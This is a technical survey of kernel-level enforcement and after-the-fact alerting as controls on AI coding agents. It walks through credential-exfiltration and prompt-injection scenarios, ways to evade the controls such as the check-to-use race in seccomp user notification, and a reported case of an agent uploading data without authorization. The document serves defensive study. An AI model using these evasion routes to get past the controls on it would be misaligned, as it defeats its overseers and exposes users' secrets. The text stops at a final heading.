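# Kernel-Level Enforcement and After-the-Fact Alerting as Controls on AI Agent Actions

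## How an agent's action reaches the operating system

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with little or no human review of each step. Many programmers now let agents edit code, install packages and run commands on their machines, usually with all the permissions of the programmer's account. Two kinds of control can limit the damage when an agent attempts a harmful action. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can block the action before it takes effect, while a monitoring system can let it proceed, record it and raise an alert afterwards. What each control can do depends on the path an action takes from the model to the disk or the network.

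### From a request to a system call

The model produces only text. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the model, a framework that executes tools, and a loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, covers agents ranging from a 100-line research baseline to a million-line production program. Their safety features also differ widely. mini-SWE-agent limits only cost and the number of steps, while OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox.

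A tool call is one request from the model to the harness. In the cycle that *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes, the model emits the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness then parses the request, starts a subprocess to run the tool, collects the result and returns it to the model for the next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a project's login code. The agent reads the source, edits two files, and calls its shell tool with the command `./run_tests.sh`. The model plays no further part until the command finishes. The command starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. That process can start others, so one command often produces a tree of processes.

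None of these processes can reach the disk or the network card directly. The kernel controls the hardware, and ordinary programs, including the harness, run outside the kernel in user space. A program that needs a file or a connection makes a system call, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) explains as a user program's request to the kernel. In the standard vocabulary, given in the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals*, a subject (here a process) requests an operation (read, write) on an object (a file, a network socket).

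Now suppose an attacker has slipped a helper file into the project's tests. The one command then produces, among a great many harmless system calls, the following:

1. The shell starts the script (the system call is `execve`).
2. The script starts Python, which opens the test files (`openat`).
3. The helper file, which Python loads along with the tests, opens the file where the user keeps credentials for a cloud account (`openat` again).
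4. The same process connects to an outside server (`connect`) and sends it the credentials.
5. The tests run and pass, and the script ends with exit code 0, the conventional sign of success.

The harness gets back the test output and the exit code, and its log shows one successful tool call. The kernel handled every process start, file access and connection during that call.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe a nearly identical case. They took a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and added an instruction to run a script, `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which grant access to other machines, and then performs the check the task needs. The agent's log shows a single tool call that exited successfully, but the system calls show the script starting, the transfer program `curl`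 opening a private key, and `curl` connecting to an outside host. The mismatch also occurs in harmless work. In an ordinary run of the same task, the agent's log recorded one snippet of code as a single action, but the snippet connected to the citation database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

More thorough logging inside the harness would not close the gap. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that instrumenting the parent agent does not instrument the child processes it starts, the scripts it generates or the compiled programs it runs.

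System calls, by contrast, give a complete record of an agent's actions but not the reasons for them. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the request "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" may reach the kernel as some file reads and the launch of a compiler and Python. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a file write that follows from sound reasoning and one that follows from a poisoned entry in the agent's memory are identical as system calls. The traces can also be long. When Zheng and colleagues staged an attack in which hidden text on a web page led an agent to send the machine's account file to a collection server, the trace ran to 521 events, which their software merged into 37.

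### Why an agent does harm

Harmful actions can start in several ways. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, file or message, which the model then follows as if the user had written them. A tool or software package can contain malicious code that its description doesn't mention. The model can make an error, such as deleting the wrong directory. An agent can also exceed its task. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the correct data locally but uploaded it to a public paste service without authorization to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

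Injection works because an agent's model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a single model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text of any file it opens and whatever its tools return. The commands it produces still run with all of the user's permissions.

That authority also matters in the test-script example, which involves no injected text. The kernel already checks every attempt to open a file against the user account's permissions. The check passes because the credentials belong to the user and the script runs as the user. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the old term "confused deputy" to an agent under injected instructions, which stays within its authority while working against the intent of its task. The same is true of the script. A useful control therefore has to apply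 a narrower rule than the one the operating system applies to the user.

### Where a control can sit

The path from prompt to system call offers several places for a control, and the log of what happened offers one more.

| Place | What a control there can examine | Refuse or record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task and other text on its way to the model | Can refuse a task outright, but not a single later action |
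| Tool call | The name of the tool and its arguments | Can refuse the call, but not what the tool does once it runs |
| Kernel | Process starts, file operations, connections | Can refuse or only record, depending on the mechanism |
| Edge of a virtual machine | File and network operations that cross the edge | Can refuse, record or hold |
| Log store | Copies of events | Can only record and alert |

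A developer can write "never read credentials" into the agent's prompt, but *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models comply with such instructions only probabilistically. A developer can also put a classifier in front of the agent to reject suspicious tasks. Neither measure addresses the test-script attack, because the user's request is harmless and the attack is in code the model may never have read.

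A check on tool calls is a stronger control, but it examines the command rather than what the command does once it runs. If the check refuses `./run_tests.sh`, the agent cannot run tests and is not much use for fixing bugs. If it allows the command, it also allows everything the script does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule against `git commit` that misses a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested a tool that validates a patch, as advertised, but also silently deletes a system file of group passwords. One filter on tool calls avoided that attack only because it refused 31 of 39 benign calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one.

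In the kernel, a control attaches to a hook, a point where added code runs when a program attempts or completes an operation. Some hooks let that code block the operation, while others only let it observe. According to *ContractWarden* (2026), Linux Security Modules, the kernel's framework for such checks, mediate file, process and socket operations, and a small eBPF program loaded there can deny an operation before it proceeds. AgentSight also loads eBPF code into the kernel, but uses it only to observe. A product described as "kernel-level" or "eBPF" therefore may or may not be able to block an agent's actions.

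Hempel and colleagues monitor similar operations from further out, by running the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and putting the monitor on the host. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts that the agent wrote all reach the edge of the virtual machine as the same file and network operations, which the monitor can release, refuse or hold for later. By design, the monitor does not cover temporary files inside the machine. In the test-script example, it would intercept the outgoing connection whatever program had opened it, but it would intercept the reading of the credentials only if the file lay outside the virtual machine.

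The last stage is the log store, which organisations usually feed into a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The SIEM applies detection rules to the collected logs and raises alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which are real and what to do about them. An alert can prompt someone to kill a process or cancel a password, but it cannot undo the logged event.

### The reference monitor

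Security engineers judge such arrangements by a standard much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the United States Air Force, which wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program he liked. A coding agent on a developer's machine poses much the same problem.

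Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the notion that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix, with subjects as rows, objects as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells. The hardware and software that carry out the idea must meet three requirements:

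- **Always invoked.** If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- **Tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism, its decisions guarantee nothing.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case. The companion volume, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

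Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, even on that program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

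The same requirements apply to controls on agents. A filter on tool calls fails the first requirement whenever a tool starts a script, because the script's operations don't pass through the filter. A kernel check meets it for the operations that its hooks cover. To resist tampering, Joos and Pradel run the agent's tools in a container separate from the monitor. The third requirement is harder to meet on Linux. ActPlane's enforcement engine is about 1,800 lines of C, which a determined reviewer could read in full, but it runs inside a kernel that nobody has verified to Anderson's standard. Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel from their threat model.

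Even a perfect reference monitor would guarantee only that each action is checked, and the list it checks against could still be wrong. Hempel and colleagues therefore separate confinement, which means that no effect leaves unless the monitor releases it, from authorization, the choice of which effects to release. They claim a guarantee only for confinement, assuming that the host and the isolation layer work as intended, and measure authorization by experiment.

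### Refusing before, or responding after

Under inline enforcement, an operation waits for a decision and takes effect only if the control allows it. In after-the-fact detection, the control analyses a record of the operation after it has taken effect, and may then respond.

A response that comes after an operation cannot prevent it, however fast the response is. In the test with the malicious patch tool, Joos and Pradel also ran AgentSentinel, a monitor that watches system events, has a language model judge them, and kills the process responsible for a bad one. It judged the deletion correctly and killed the process, but the password file was already gone. Their own system, AgentBouncer, denied the deletion, and the agent went on to finish its task. Responses from inside the kernel are not always preventive either. ActPlane offers both kinds there. Its "block" denies an operation before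 it happens, and its "kill" ends the responsible process afterward.

Stopping an action also limits what observers can learn from it. Bühler and colleagues point out that when a sandbox blocks a step, the steps that depend on it never run. AgentSpy instead lets an attack run to completion inside an isolated machine, so each step that matches a rule raises its own alert. This suits an audit of a suspicious skill but would be a poor way to protect real credentials.

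Comparing inline enforcement with after-the-fact detection therefore means answering several questions, all of which apply to the test script. Can a response to an alert arrive before the credentials leave the machine, or before someone uses them? How much delay do checks add when a single test run makes so many system calls? How often does inline enforcement refuse a legitimate action (a false block), and how often does legitimate activity set off an alert (a false alert)? How much harm gets past each control? What evidence remains for someone else to establish later what the agent did and what the control prevented?

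## How the kernel intercepts an action and refuses it

In the test-script example, a helper file opens the user's cloud credentials and then sends them to an outside server. Both operations pass through several kernel hooks, only some of which can make an operation fail.

### Opening the credentials file

The helper file runs inside Python, so the request comes from a Python process. On a typical Linux machine the kernel handles it in this order:

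1. Python places the number of the system call `openat` and its arguments in processor registers and switches the processor into the kernel. One argument is a pointer, meaning the memory address where the file's path is stored. The path itself stays in Python's memory.
2. The kernel runs any seccomp filters that apply to the process. Seccomp is a Linux facility that filters system calls by their number and arguments.
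3. The kernel reaches `sys_enter`, a tracepoint. Tracepoints are marked places in the kernel's code where monitoring programs can attach.
4. The kernel copies the path into its own memory and follows it, directory by directory, to the file. It also checks the user's ordinary permissions, which allow the access.
5. The kernel calls the LSM hook `file_open` and hands over the file it has found. A security module attached there returns zero to allow the open, or an error code to refuse it.
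6. If no module objects, the kernel gives Python a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. If a module returns an error, Python gets that error and no descriptor.
7. The kernel reaches a second tracepoint, `sys_exit`, where monitoring programs can read the result.

A refusal at step 5 reaches the helper file as an ordinary permission error, usually `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). The process keeps running and can handle the error, crash or try something else. The error code doesn't identify the rule that caused it, so ActPlane and AgentBouncer send the agent a separate explanation through the harness.

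Refusing an action at the wrong hook can leave part of it done. When a program opens a file that doesn't exist yet and asks for it to be created, Linux creates the file before calling `file_open`, so a refusal at that hook leaves an empty file on the disk. *ContractWarden* reports this behaviour in its tests of ActPlane, and avoids it in its own system by also attaching to `inode_create`, a hook that runs before the file exists. The system also uses separate hooks for truncating, deleting and renaming files, because these operations can happen without a call to `file_open`.

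### Connecting to the server

To reach the server, Python first creates a socket, the kernel object that represents one end of a connection. The hook `socket_create` can refuse this step. Python then calls `connect` with a pointer to the server's address. The kernel copies the address into its own memory, calls the hook `socket_connect`, and starts the connection only if the hook allows it. Data leaves the machine in later calls such as `send`, which pass through another hook, `socket_sendmsg`.

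A rule at `socket_connect` cannot check the domain name, web address or content, because the call does not contain them. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package from a registry and uploading stolen data both appear as a connection to some numeric address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. AgentBouncer therefore allows connections only within the machine or to its own proxy, a program that relays web traffic. The proxy decrypts each request, and the system uses the full web address and content to decide whether to allow it.

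### Which hooks can refuse

| Mechanism | Where it runs | What it can examine | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Marked places in the kernel, including the start and end of system calls | Arguments and results | No |
| Kernel probe | Almost any kernel function | The function's arguments and result | Only through a special override on some functions |
| Seccomp filter | Before the system call begins | Call number and raw argument values | Yes |
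| Seccomp user notification | At the same point, but a separate process decides | The same, plus the process's memory | Yes, but its approvals are unsafe |
| LSM hook | Just before the operation takes effect | The kernel's own file and socket objects | Yes, at most hooks |
| Landlock | At LSM hooks | Files and network ports | Yes, by rules the process sets for itself |

**Tracepoints and probes** suit monitoring. An eBPF program attached to one can copy out the arguments of every system call and can send a signal that ends the process, but its return value doesn't stop the call. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system that attaches eBPF code to the `sys_enter` tracepoint and checks each call against a policy. The sample handler for `read` ends by calling a check, but the paper doesn't explain how a failed check would prevent the read. The system also runs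 the agent on gVisor, a program that handles system calls outside the host's kernel and could refuse them.

**Seccomp filters** can refuse a system call, but only on the basis of its number, its argument values and some metadata. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the actions a filter can return include allowing the call, logging and allowing it, blocking it and returning an error, and blocking it and ending the process. If several filters apply, the kernel takes the most restrictive action. Child processes inherit their parent's filters, so a filter on the shell would also cover the script and Python.

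However, a filter cannot follow pointers to read the memory that holds server addresses and file paths. It can refuse every `connect`, but it cannot single out connections to one server or distinguish the credentials file from a test file. The Linux kernel documentation warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other protections, potentially including an LSM.

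LSM hooks are the points in Linux where security modules make decisions. Established modules such as SELinux and AppArmor use them, and eBPF programs can too. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* describes two purposes for these eBPF programs, system-wide access control and auditing. The original code change, in a commit by Borkmann, places an empty function at every hook. An eBPF program attaches to that function and changes its return value. At hooks that return no value, the program can only observe. Loading these programs required a powerful administrator privilege, which an agent running as an ordinary user lacks.

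eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* explains that a program returns 0 to allow an operation, such as creating a socket, and an error code to block it. When a developer attaches the program to a control group (a set of processes that the kernel manages together), the meaning is reversed, so 0 blocks the operation and 1 allows it. Code copied from one setting to the other without changing the return values would allow operations it was meant to block.

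**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself without administrator privileges. The process lists the directories it may use and, on recent kernels, the network ports it may connect to. Every program it starts inherits these restrictions, and none can remove them. Nono, an open-source launcher for AI agents, starts the agent under Landlock rules on Linux and under Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, on macOS.

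If a developer starts the coding agent this way, with access to the project and the system libraries but not to the cloud credentials, the helper file's attempt to open the credentials fails, even though neither the agent nor the launcher has examined it. Landlock's network rules offer less protection because they name ports rather than servers. If the agent may use port 443, the helper file may use it too. The list is also fixed in advance. *ContractWarden* notes that Landlock doesn't automatically express a rule such as "after reading this file, a process may not use the network".

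### The gap between check and use

A control that reads arguments at the start of a system call may approve something other than what the kernel then does. Suppose the helper file runs two threads, strands of execution that share the same memory. The attack takes four steps:

1. The first thread calls `openat` with a pointer to the path of a harmless test file.
2. The control follows the pointer, reads the harmless path and approves.
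3. The second thread overwrites the path in memory with that of the credentials file.
4. The kernel copies the path, which now leads to the credentials, and opens them.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also affects monitoring, because a log entry written at `sys_enter` would contain the harmless file's name.

Seccomp filters avoid the problem by never following pointers, but this means they can't identify the file a call concerns. LSM hooks avoid the problem and can still identify the file, because the kernel copies the path and finds the file before it calls `file_open`. The hook checks that file, and the kernel then opens the same one if the hook allows it, so overwriting the path in Python's memory no longer has any effect. `socket_connect` similarly checks the kernel's copy of the address. Zheng and colleagues say that ActPlane's `block` has this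 property, leaving no gap between check and use.

Seccomp user notification brings the problem back. It lets a filter pass the decision about a call to a supervisor, a separate process in user space. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the sequence. The kernel suspends the calling thread and notifies the supervisor, which may read the caller's memory to find out which path a pointer refers to. If the supervisor then supplies a return value, such as a permission error, the kernel never executes the call. If it tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the arguments from the caller's memory again.

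Only the suspended thread waits while the supervisor decides, so another thread can rewrite the path in the meantime. This makes approvals unsafe, although refusals still hold. A comment in a kernel patch archived by Openwall (2019) describes the attack and states that the notifier "_cannot_ be used to implement a security policy". The Linux man-pages also rule it out for security decisions about system calls, because such decisions would be "inherently race-prone". Kernel developers built the notifier so that a privileged process could perform operations for a less privileged one, such as mounting a disk for a container.

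That original purpose suggests a safer design, in which the supervisor copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file itself and hands the caller the resulting file descriptor. Any later change to the caller's copy of the path has no effect. Since Linux 5.14, the supervisor can hand over the descriptor and answer the notification in a single step, according to the Linux man-pages. The design doesn't work for `execve`, because a supervisor cannot start a program in place of the calling process. An approved `execve` has to continue in the kernel, which reads the path from memory that the caller's other threads may have changed. The Linux kernel documentation states that a newer seccomp option, which restarts interrupted calls, neither takes a snapshot of the arguments nor prevents this race.

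AgentBouncer appears to use seccomp user notification. Joos and Pradel write that a seccomp profile makes the kernel pass file, execution, network and process-management calls to the AgentBouncer process before executing them. They don't say how the system guards against a program that rewrites its arguments after the check. AgentBouncer may open files on the caller's behalf, but this is a guess based on its requirement for Linux 5.14 or newer, the release that introduced the single-step handover. Opening files this way would still leave program starts exposed to argument rewriting.

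If AgentBouncer instead tells the kernel to continue, an attacker has plenty of time to overwrite the path. A language model takes 3.3 seconds to judge each call that no stored rule or earlier decision covers, while a thread can overwrite a path in well under a microsecond. The 340 attacks in the evaluation pursue goals such as deleting system files or uploading data, and the paper describes none that tries to exploit this delay. The results show how well AgentBouncer judges undisguised requests for harmful operations, but not how it would fare against a program written to deceive it. One remedy would be an LSM rule behind the supervisor, so that a rewritten path to the credentials would still fail at `file_open`.

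AgentBouncer's stored decisions create a slower version of the same problem, which the AgentBouncer paper describes. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then overwrites the script, the system allows the new version based on the old decision. The damage is limited because the new script's file and network operations still need approval.

### Denying an operation and killing a process

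Zheng and colleagues implement ActPlane's `block` response with eBPF programs on LSM hooks, and its `kill` response, which acts after the operation, with tracepoints. A third response, `notify`, only sends the agent a message.

How much a kill prevents depends on which operation triggers it. One of ActPlane's example rules kills `git commit` unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The kill is triggered when the `git` program has started but has not yet done any work, so it should arrive before a commit exists. A kill triggered by a deletion would come too late, so the ActPlane example that protects a data directory uses `block`. A kill triggered by `connect` may end the process before it sends any data, but the connection attempt still reaches the server.

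Killing a process, unlike returning a permission error, prevents it from trying another route, such as a second copy of the credentials or a different way out to the network. Zheng and colleagues recommend `block` for an agent that writes to the wrong directory by mistake, because it can correct itself, and `kill` for a compromised agent that writes outside its permitted area. In the second case, the first forbidden write has already gone through by the time the process dies. When the researchers had a language model translate 607 policies from real projects into ActPlane rules, 29 percent of the resulting clauses used `block`, 5 percent used `kill`, and 66 percent only notified.

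Killing a process can prevent the operation that triggered the kill. Seccomp's kill action ends the process without executing the system call, which also rules out a second attempt. Product comparisons therefore need to establish whether each product kills the process before or after the operation runs.

### Attaching the rules in time, and to the right process

A hook that can refuse an operation is useful only if the right rule is in place when the operation arrives. ContractWarden, which enforces its rules through eBPF programs on LSM hooks, addresses three ways this can go wrong. For each listed file, a person chooses whether to allow access, deny it, or let the task read the file but then block the task's network access.

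If a control launches the test script and only then looks up the process to attach rules to it, the script may read the credentials first. *ContractWarden* prevents this by holding the process until its rules are in place. The launcher creates a child process that only waits for a signal, then sends the rules and a reference to that process to a privileged background program. This program verifies who sent the request and which process it concerns, installs the rules, attaches them to the process and reads them back to confirm. The launcher signals the child to run the agent's command only if all of these steps succeed.

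An attacker can evade a check at `connect` alone by connecting before reading the credentials. In the original example, the helper file reads the credentials and then connects, so the check would catch it. If the process connects first, it has not yet read anything sensitive, so the check allows the connection. The process can then read the credentials and send them through the open connection without calling `connect` again. ContractWarden therefore checks when a process creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends. It also checks the ordinary file call `write`, which Linux lets programs use on a socket. In the corresponding tests, a process could send data before it read the protected file, but afterwards `send`, `sendto`, `sendmsg` and `write` all failed.

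The third danger comes from reused numbers. Linux identifies each process by a number, which it can give to a new process once the first has ended. A control that stores "process 4312 has read the credentials" may later restrict an unrelated process 4312, or apply an old permission to a dangerous one. ContractWarden attaches its marks to the kernel's own object for the process, so the marks disappear when the object does. It does the same for files, whose numbers the kernel also reuses. A seccomp supervisor has the same problem, because the process that triggered a notification may die and the supervisor may then read the memory of a different process with the same number. The Linux man-pages advise supervisors to open the memory file first and then check with the kernel that the notification is still valid.

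*ContractWarden* tests 19 properties of this kind, including the gate, the checks at each send and the reuse of process numbers. The researchers ran each test 30 times in random order and judged it by what the system calls returned and what happened to the files and connections, rather than by the system's own log. All 570 runs passed. On the same tests, a fixed version of ActPlane passed nine, partly passed four and failed three. Two tests were unsupported, and one measured something that ActPlane defines differently. The main causes of ActPlane's mixed results were the missing check at each send, the empty files left after a refused creation, and differences in how the two systems pass restrictions along and identify files.

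The researchers say they derived the 19 properties from their own threat model, which makes the tests fit ContractWarden better than ActPlane. They ran each test only once on ActPlane, and the tests leave out many rules that ActPlane can express and ContractWarden can't. Repeating the tests to reach a total of 570 can expose timing faults, which matter for a gate, but it doesn't broaden the list of attacks. One of the 19 properties is a documented limit. For files created after the rules are in place, a rule on a directory covers 31 levels of subdirectories but not the 32nd, and the test passes if the protection ends there. The tests are good evidence that the three placement problems have working solutions on Linux, but not that a determined attacker would find no other way out. The researchers list tests with realistic agents as future work.

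### macOS, Windows and the edge of a virtual machine

Apple's Endpoint Security interface separates refusing an action from recording it. A security program can subscribe to two types of event. For an authorisation event, such as a program start or a file open, macOS suspends the operation until the security program replies or a deadline passes. For a notification event, macOS reports what has happened and doesn't wait. The security program makes the authorisation decision in user space, as with seccomp user notification, but macOS sends the request after the kernel has identified the file. The reply therefore applies to the file that the kernel will open, rather than to a path that the caller can still change. This suggests that the weakness of seccomp user notification comes from how early it intercepts a call, not from where the deciding program runs. Endpoint Security has no authorisation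 event for ordinary internet connections, so a developer would need Apple's separate interface for network filters to stop the helper file's upload.

On Windows, security products usually install a kernel driver that registers callbacks, which are functions the kernel calls when certain events occur. A callback for new processes can stop a process from starting. A file-system filter can reject an open or a deletion before it reaches the disk, and a network filter can block a connection. Other callbacks, such as those for new threads, only notify the driver and cannot block the event.

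Interception can also happen outside the agent's operating system, as in the virtual-machine design by Hempel and colleagues. Code inside the virtual machine cannot skip a check made outside it, even if that code takes over the machine's kernel. However, the host has less information about each request, because the operation arrives from the virtual machine as a whole and the monitor cannot easily determine which process inside requested it.

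A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between these designs. It carries out most system calls itself, so it can refuse any of them and act on its own copy of the arguments. Lu and colleagues rate this approach highly for both security and ease of deployment. They count one published vulnerability for it in ten years, compared with 37 for Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel. These counts also depend on how many people use and examine each product. They give full virtual machines the same security rating but a lower one for ease of deployment, because setting them up requires privileges that many cloud customers don't have.

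## How the decision to allow or refuse is made

The `file_open` hook can stop the helper file from opening the user's cloud credentials, but it receives no information about the reason for the request. If the user had asked the agent to deploy the project to the cloud, a deployment tool would open the same file in the same way, and refusing the request would make the task impossible. A control therefore needs a way to connect an operation with what the user wants. It can apply a rule written in advance, record what may have influenced the process, or use a language model to judge the request.

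### What developers ask of their agents

Many projects already contain rules for agents in instruction files, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. As part of the ActPlane work, Zheng and colleagues collected 84 such files from 64 popular code repositories. They had language models split the files into 2,116 statements and label each one, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100. About 64 percent of the statements (1,361) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does, and the rest described the project.

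| What a check of the policy needs | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` over `let` in code |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| The order of several events, or the flow of data between them | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

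Kernel hooks could enforce the 607 policies in the last two rows. Policies about file contents suit a linter, a program that checks source code for errors and style problems. Policies about the order of events or the flow of data are the smallest group, but 81 percent of the repositories contain at least one.

Most policies also leave out details that an enforcement rule would need. Excluding policies about reasoning and style, 73.6 percent depend on context. For 64.2 percent, the missing context is in the project. For example, "the full test suite" doesn't name a command, and only someone who has read the repository can supply it. For another 9.4 percent, the missing context is in the current task, as with a ban on updating dependencies without approval. The published percentages imply that only about 80 of the 607 policies within reach of the kernel name every command and path a rule would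 need.

These figures come from a sample weighted towards recent AI-agent projects. The instruction files mostly govern ordinary development work, and developers write them for an agent that is trying to comply. The study is good evidence of a gap between written policies and system events, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks a kernel rule could stop.

### Fixed rules on paths, programs and addresses

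The simplest rule specifies an operation, an object and a verdict. One project in the study mounts its cloud storage as an ordinary directory, so deleting a file there deletes the stored data. The ActPlane rule for this project blocks the agent from deleting anything under `/data/moltbot`. The kernel can apply this rule without any history or model. The same request always gets the same answer, so a developer can test the rule before relying on it.

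Lu and colleagues write such rules in formal logic. Their rule for a protected directory is that if the path of a file *e* matches `/secure/*`, then P(*e*, Agent) = ∅, meaning the agent has no permissions on that file. One of their permissions, `Visible`, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, so the agent could use a password that never enters the model's context. A solver, a program that finds contradictions between logical statements, checks a proposed configuration against general principles. One principle is that a downloaded script must never have more permissions than the agent that runs it.

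Someone still has to translate each permission into system calls. For example, `sendfile` copies data from a file to a network socket, so it needs permission to read the file and write to the socket. If the translation overlooked `sendfile`, an agent could use it to send out data in violation of the policy. The solver could not find this gap because it checks the policy and not the translation. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments.

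Rules that name programs are easy to sidestep. An ActPlane rule on `git commit` misses a commit made by a different Git client, although that client's file writes and connections still reach the hooks. A harder problem is that the right decision can depend on the task. Joos and Pradel give the example of `~/.bashrc`, a script that runs whenever the user opens a shell. An agent asked to add a directory to the user's command path has good reason to append a line to it, but one asked to update a README file does not. An attacker could use the same write to run malicious code later. No fixed rule on that file suits both tasks. When the researchers had AgentBouncer apply only its preset rules and refuse everything else, it stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent completed 8 percent of its tasks instead of 73 percent.

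Developers could instead write new rules for each project or task. Zheng and colleagues give this job to an agent, since it already reads the repository and can work out which command runs the tests. In the translation trial mentioned earlier, the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and cost about three cents per policy. Only two of the 607 policies needed a second attempt before they compiled. Compiling shows only that a rule is well formed, so the researchers used cross-checks by two language-model agents and a human review of 100 translations to check whether the rules expressed what the developer meant.

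An agent under an attacker's influence might write itself a permissive rule. Zheng and colleagues limit the damage by ranking rules by when they were loaded. Rules that a privileged program loads before the agent starts apply to the agent and every process it creates. The agent can add restrictions later, but a checker in the kernel rejects any change that would weaken an inherited rule, including a new label that would satisfy one of the rule's exceptions. Injected instructions therefore cannot lift a user's own rule protecting the cloud credentials, but if only a rule written by the agent protects them, the protection depends on the agent's good behaviour.

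In *ContractWarden*, a person chooses how to treat each listed file. A language model can propose the choices, but the person must confirm every entry. The system rejects a contract with missing, duplicate or unknown files. Files not on the list get no protection, and if the person approves a wrong entry, the system applies the wrong rule.

### Labels that follow the data

One policy in the repository study prohibits data from `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords and keys, from reaching the network. A process may still read the file and open connections. To enforce the policy, the control therefore needs a record of the read when the process later tries to use the network. It keeps this record as a label, a mark on a process or file showing what may have influenced it, and passes the label on as data moves.

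In *ContractWarden*, the contract for a task τ is a function from the set R of listed files to three possible treatments:

Γ_τ : R → {`allow`, `deny`, `no_egress`}

The last of these, `no_egress`, lets a process read the file but then bars it from the network.

Every process or file *x* carries a state S(*x*) = ⟨L(*x*), E(*x*)⟩. L is a row of 64 bits that records which tasks have influenced *x*, and E is a single bit that bars network access when it is 1. When information may have flowed from one object to another, the receiver's new state is the join of the two:

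⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so each bit of the result is 1 if either input bit is 1. A join can therefore add a mark but never remove one. The system performs a join when a process creates a child, which takes on the parent's state. A file takes on the state of any process that gets write access to it, and a process takes on the state of any file it gets read access to.

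Suppose process A belongs to task 1 and process B to task 2, and task 1's contract marks the credentials `no_egress`. A copies the credentials into a temporary file, and B reads them from that file. Each cell below lists the tasks in L, then the value of E.

| Event | Process A | Temporary file | Process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}, 0 | none, 0 | {2}, 0 |
| A opens the credentials | {1}, 1 | none, 0 | {2}, 0 |
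| A opens the temporary file to write | {1}, 1 | {1}, 1 | {2}, 0 |
| B opens the temporary file to read | {1}, 1 | {1}, 1 | {1, 2}, 1 |
| B tries to use the network | {1}, 1 | {1}, 1 | Refused |

B never opened the credentials and isn't a child of A, so a control that passed labels only from parent to child would have let B connect. ContractWarden refused the connection when the researchers tested this case. It also carries labels through pipes, which feed one program's output into another, and through sockets between processes on the same machine.

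According to the paper's list of hooks, the system updates labels for regular files when a process opens them, but for pipes when data passes through. The temporary file might therefore stay unmarked if a process opened it before reading the credentials and then wrote them to it. None of the 19 published test descriptions mentions this order of events.

#### Why labels spread too far

ContractWarden's labels record only that data may have moved. If A opens the temporary file for writing and writes only the word "done", the file still receives the mark. Any process that later reads the file loses its network access, and so do the processes that read what it writes. A test run that legitimately needs to read the credentials could mark a shared log this way, and a package installer that later read the log could no longer download anything. Deleting the entry from the contract doesn't remove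 the marks from existing processes and files. The ban covers every outside server because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations.

The harness itself could lose network access. Harnesses commonly collect a command's output through a pipe. If the command has read a `no_egress` file, the label should pass through the pipe to the harness, which could then no longer reach a model hosted on another company's servers. This block would serve the label's purpose, because the output might contain the credentials and the harness would send it to that company, but the agent would stop working. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

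The remedy is declassification, the controlled removal of a label. *ContractWarden* has no such mechanism. It suggests leaving the decision to a trusted component outside the task, because a program that could clear its own label could declare stolen data safe. In ActPlane, a rule's author can clear that rule's labels, but an agent cannot clear labels from rules it inherited.

Zheng and colleagues also write that starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels, which eases the problem. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that a process passes its labels to its children. If an agent could clear a label by starting another program, so could an attacker, and the paper doesn't explain who may clear labels this way. None of the 607 translated policies used declassification, so they offer no evidence on how well it works.

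### Rules about the order of events

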